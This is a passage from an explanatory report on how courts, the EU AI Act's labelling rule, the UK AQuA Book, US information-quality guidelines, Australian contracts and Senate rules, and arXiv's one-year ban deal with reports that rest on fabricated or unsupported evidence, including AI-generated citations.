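Courts can generally review only "final agency action" under the Administrative Procedure Act, which means the agency has finished deciding and its decision determines someone's rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. HHS argued that its funding notices weren't final because it hadn't yet chosen any grantees. Cooper disagreed, because the notices already excluded applicants whose programmes didn't meet the new conditions. The Make America Healthy Again report was also finished, but it excluded no one. If HHS later used the same false evidence to justify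 a regulation or a grant decision, a court could examine the evidence then.

### When a court can act on bad evidence

A plaintiff also needs an injury that a court recognises. Hennepin County and the Planned Parenthood affiliate hadn't applied for the new grants, but Cooper accepted that losing a fair chance to compete for them was a sufficient injury. A parent who read the Make America Healthy Again report and believed a false claim would find this requirement much harder to meet.

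A court can carry out this kind of review only if the law behind the decision gives it a standard to apply. Congress had written that Tier 1 money was for programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", so Cooper could compare the notices with those words. In *Lincoln v. Vigil*, an earlier Supreme Court case, the Indian Health Service had ended a programme it funded from a general budget. The spending law never mentioned the programme, so the courts had no standard for reviewing the decision. An agency with that much freedom could presumably cite an invented study and still avoid this kind of review.

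Courts also depend on the parties to find the errors. Fabricated references are easy to litigate, because a lawyer can list the failed searches in a short sworn statement and the other side can refute it by producing the article. Poor weighing of real evidence is much harder to challenge. If HHS had cited seven real but weak studies and left out twenty better ones, the plaintiffs would have needed experts to explain what was missing, and HHS could have answered with its own experts. A judge who must respect reasonable differences of opinion might then have accepted the agency's reading of the evidence.

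Even a successful challenge may only send the agency back to write a better explanation. HHS published its 2026 notices less than nine months after Howell struck down its 2025 conditions, and it could try again with real studies and clearer definitions. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't cover private firms' reports, so a client in the position Australia was in with Deloitte has to rely on its contract to recover any money.

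Court review is also slow, even on an emergency timetable. Cooper ruled 54 days after HHS cancelled the grants, and by then the Planned Parenthood affiliate had begun laying off the staff who ran its programme.

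## Rules on disclosure, review and responsibility

Few bad reports reach court, so readers depend mostly on rules that apply before or soon after publication. Some require publishers to disclose that AI wrote a text, while others require someone to check it, correct it or take responsibility for it. The rules come from an EU law, a British civil service manual, American guidelines, contracts, parliaments and journals.

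### When the EU requires a label

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act applies to "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. A deployer that uses AI to generate or alter text that informs the public about a matter of public interest must tell readers it has done so. The main exception applies only if the text has gone through human review or editorial control, and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

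Article 50(4) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that a law amending the Act came into force on 27 July, but it didn't postpone Article 50(4). The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the only delay was to the requirement that AI companies build machine-readable marks into their systems' output. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

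The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define "public interest" broadly to include public services, health, the environment and the economy. Nearly any policy report for the public would qualify, but internal documents and a consultant's private advice to a client would not. A report that an agent wrote in June needs a label if it was first published in September, but not if it was first published in July.

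A company that breaks the labelling rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €60 million for a consultancy with a turnover of €2 billion, and €750,000 for an EU agency such as ENISA. The fine is for a missing label, so a publisher can't be fined under this article for a false claim in a properly labelled report.

### What counts as review

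The Commission sets a fairly high standard for the exception. Human review means that someone who knows the subject deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks the facts. Editorial control means that an editor has the power to approve, change or reject the text and uses that power on substantive grounds, including the trustworthiness of the sources. Spelling checks, automated reviews and hasty approvals don't qualify. If one AI system edits another's article and a person only corrects the grammar, the article needs a label.

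DEWR's staff checked the formatting of Deloitte's footnotes, but that would probably not have met this standard. The exception also lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the reviewer has signed off. Using AI to format citations, as Deloitte's team did with ChatGPT, could count as a substantive change if the tool replaces one cited work with another, because that changes the evidence. These are the Commission's interpretations, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one.

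It may be hard to prove that a review took place. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary set of commitments that organisations can sign to show that they comply. Signatories outside the media must have a policy that names the person or organisation with editorial responsibility, gives their contact details, and describes the staff and procedures for review. But they don't have to document the review of any particular text. A regulator who asks whether anyone reviewed a certain report could therefore receive the policy but no evidence that anyone followed it.

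The exception also gives publishers a reason to overstate their reviews, because a reviewed text needs no label. A good argument for keeping the exception is that if every report made with any AI help had to carry a label, most reports soon would, and readers would ignore the labels. Even so, an auditor needs to know what AI did in a reviewed report.

### Four roles in the British civil service

The UK Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) is mainly about who checks an analysis. It covers all analysis for government, including work by outside firms, and the 2025 edition defines four roles:

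| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Commissioner | Requests the analysis and accepts it as fit for purpose |
| Analyst | Designs the analysis, carries it out and checks it |
| Assurer | Reviews the analyst's checks, adds others and reports errors |
| Approver | Examines the work of both and confirms that the checking was adequate |

One person may hold several roles in a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must always be separate. A team can fill a role as long as one individual is accountable for it. An agent could therefore do most of the analyst's work, but a person would have to be accountable for it. The same would apply if a second agent did the assurer's checks.

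The manual distinguishes verification, which establishes that an analysis meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that it suits its purpose. Reproducing an agent's regression is verification, so the assurer also has to validate the regression by asking whether it compares the right groups of people.

How much checking a project needs depends on how likely errors are and how much harm they could do. New methods, which would usually include agents, need more checking. If there isn't time for enough checking, the analyst should tell the commissioner which risks remain, and an assurance statement should record the limits.

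The manual sets no fines. Some of its requirements are mandatory, while others allow a department to explain why it didn't comply. The accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for a department's spending, is accountable for having suitable checks in place. Earlier experience suggests this leaves gaps. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) examined 75 models that departments considered critical to their business and found no public information about 45 of them. Three bodies had some responsibility for model quality across government, but none had overall responsibility.

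One of the manual's examples shows how an organisation can explain an error well. After the Department for Education miscalculated school funding for 2024–25, it investigated why its own checks had missed the error, then commissioned and published an independent review. Readers learn far more from this than from DEWR's notice of "identified corrections".

### American correction requests

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued guidelines in 2002 under the Information Quality Act of 2000. They require federal agencies to review information before releasing it and to let affected people request corrections. For influential statistics, agencies must disclose enough about their data and methods for a qualified outsider to reproduce the results. In 2019, OMB told agencies to aim to reply to correction requests within 120 days and to answer each argument about data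 quality.

These guidelines apply whether or not AI was involved, so nobody has to prove that a chatbot invented a reference. They can also apply to a consultant's report if the agency publishes it in a way that suggests agreement with it.

They are hard to enforce. The agency decides both the complaint against it and any internal appeal. In a 2006 dispute over health advice about salt, a federal appeals court held that the Act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information. If the agency rejects a request, the requester usually has to wait until the agency uses the information in a decision that a court can review, as HHS did with its teenage pregnancy grants.

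### Contracts and parliamentary evidence

A government that buys a report can set its own rules in the contract. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses on suppliers' use of AI, which are binding only once an agency puts them in a contract. In November 2025, after the Deloitte affair, the government also published a plan for AI in the public service that included clearer expectations of consultants. DEWR could base its refund demand partly on Deloitte's own disclosure policy, but another firm might not have had one. A contract could instead require the client's approval for each use of AI, delivery of the execution logs, and repayment if a claim behind a recommendation proves unsupported.

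In 2023 a group of Australian academics apologised for a submission to a Senate inquiry into consulting firms. The submission contained false allegations about several firms, including Deloitte. Google's chatbot Bard had generated the allegations, and one of the academics took responsibility for using it.

Under an Australian Senate resolution of 1988, witnesses must not give evidence that they know to be false, or that they don't believe on reasonable grounds to be substantially true. A breach can be a contempt of parliament. The second part of the rule fits unchecked AI output fairly well, because someone who copies a claim from a chatbot may sincerely believe it without reasonable grounds. It is uncertain whether a committee would treat a careless written submission this way.

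### A one-year ban and the rule on authors

In 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors both said that AI can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Under their guidance, the human authors are responsible for everything in the paper and should disclose how they used AI.

arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, added a penalty in May 2026. FlowingData (2026) quotes the statement by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section. If a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check what a language model wrote, they may not submit anything for a year. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept each of their papers before arXiv will. Examples of such evidence include invented references and a chatbot's stray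 comments to its user. The Next Web describes the ban as the first formal penalty of its kind from a major preprint platform.

Dietterich argues that one such lapse means "we can't trust anything in the paper". That is too strong, since a paper with a bad reference list can still contain a sound proof. The ban makes more sense as a deterrent, because the server can't check the proof but can easily look up the references. Even looking up references may be too much work across all its submissions. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

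The ban also does little about citations to papers that don't support the claim. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, counts these among the subtler faults that remain when tools retrieve real papers. Such citations are rarely incontrovertible evidence, because people have always misread papers too.

### One unsupported claim under each rule

Suppose a consultancy uses an AI research agent to write a report for an employment ministry. The report recommends a national training scheme on the grounds that a smaller scheme raised employment by 4.2 percentage points, but the evaluation it cites found that gain only among people under 25. The ministry publishes the report, and a reader notices the mistake. The table shows how each rule would apply to this report.

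| Rule | Who must disclose | Who must correct or explain | Who pays or faces a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Probably the consultancy, unless the exception applies | Nobody | Whoever failed to label the report |
| AQuA Book | The analyst and assurer, about known limitations | The department | Nobody automatically |
| US guidelines | The agency, about data and methods if the report is influential | The agency, if an affected person asks | Nobody |
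| Australian contract | The consultancy, if the contract says so | The consultancy, if the contract says so | The consultancy, within the contract's limits |
| Senate resolution | Nobody, about AI as such | The consultancy, if it gave the report to an inquiry | The consultancy, if it had no reasonable grounds for the claim |
| arXiv's ban | Nobody, under the ban itself | The authors, if they post the report there | Probably nobody, because the evaluation exists |
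| Journal norms | The authors, about their use of AI | The authors, if a journal publishes the work | The authors, if the journal retracts it |

The EU row is the least certain, because the consultancy used the AI but the ministry published the text. In the Commission's view, a company is not a deployer if it hires an advertising agency and has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI. An organisation that only distributes someone else's AI-generated text is not a deployer either. The ministry could argue that it only distributed the text, and the consultancy could reply that it only sent a private document to a client.

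The European Commission seems to expect deployers in long production chains to take steps to make sure the label reaches readers, for instance through their contracts. The consultancy should therefore have labelled the report and required the ministry to keep the label. If the ministry had decided how the firm would use AI, it might be a deployer too. This gives clients an awkward incentive not to supervise their consultants' AI closely, because doing so brings a legal duty they may otherwise avoid.

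If an expert at the ministry had reviewed the report thoroughly and still missed the age limit, it would need no label, because the law requires a real check but doesn't require that the check find every error. The reader who found the mistake could complain to a regulator about a missing label, but Article 50(4) gives that reader no way to have the 4.2 points corrected. The American guidelines provide one if the reader counts as affected, as a jobseeker or a rival training company probably would.

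Of these rules, the AQuA Book's do the most to prevent the mistake, because they require somebody other than the analyst to check the work for errors before anyone relies on it. The department that commissioned the work remains accountable for meeting the book's requirements, even if the consultancy supplies the analyst, the assurer and the approver.

### Whether one named person should answer for a report

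Several of these rules call for identifying who is responsible, by name or role. The AQuA Book requires one accountable individual per role. The Commission wants readers to be able to identify who holds editorial responsibility, though that can be a company or a job title.

Naming one responsible person is most useful when many people share the work. Deloitte's authors, its reviewers and DEWR's staff could each have assumed that someone else had opened the sources. A person named on the report has a reason to find out whether anyone did, and to delay publication if nobody did. Readers also know whom to question. An AI agent can't take this role because it loses nothing when it is wrong.

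The main objection is that signing doesn't give anyone the ability to check the work. An agent may have read hundreds of pages and run dozens of models, while the signatory may see only the finished text the afternoon before publication. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The organisation that set the deadline can dismiss the signatory and carry on as before.

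Simple arithmetic supports the objection. If a report has 200 citations and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes more than 33 hours. A signatory with four hours could check 24, and if those were chosen at random, there would be a 12% chance of including the citation for the 4.2 points. But if the recommendation depends on only ten citations, checking those would take less than two hours. The signatory's job is feasible if someone first identifies the claims the recommendation depends on and provides the sources and logs behind them.

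Requiring a named signatory is worthwhile only if that person has access to the evidence, enough time, knowledge of the subject and the power to refuse to sign. The statement they sign should list what they checked and what they didn't, much as an assurance statement records the limits of an analysis. The list protects a careful signatory from blame for faults in parts they didn't check, and it shows when an organisation allowed too little time for the review.

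The person who answers for a report also doesn't have to bear the penalty for its errors. The firm can refund the client's fee and the ministry can correct its website, while the named person explains how the error got through. If that person bears the whole penalty, sensible experts will refuse to sign, and people who don't understand the report will sign it instead.
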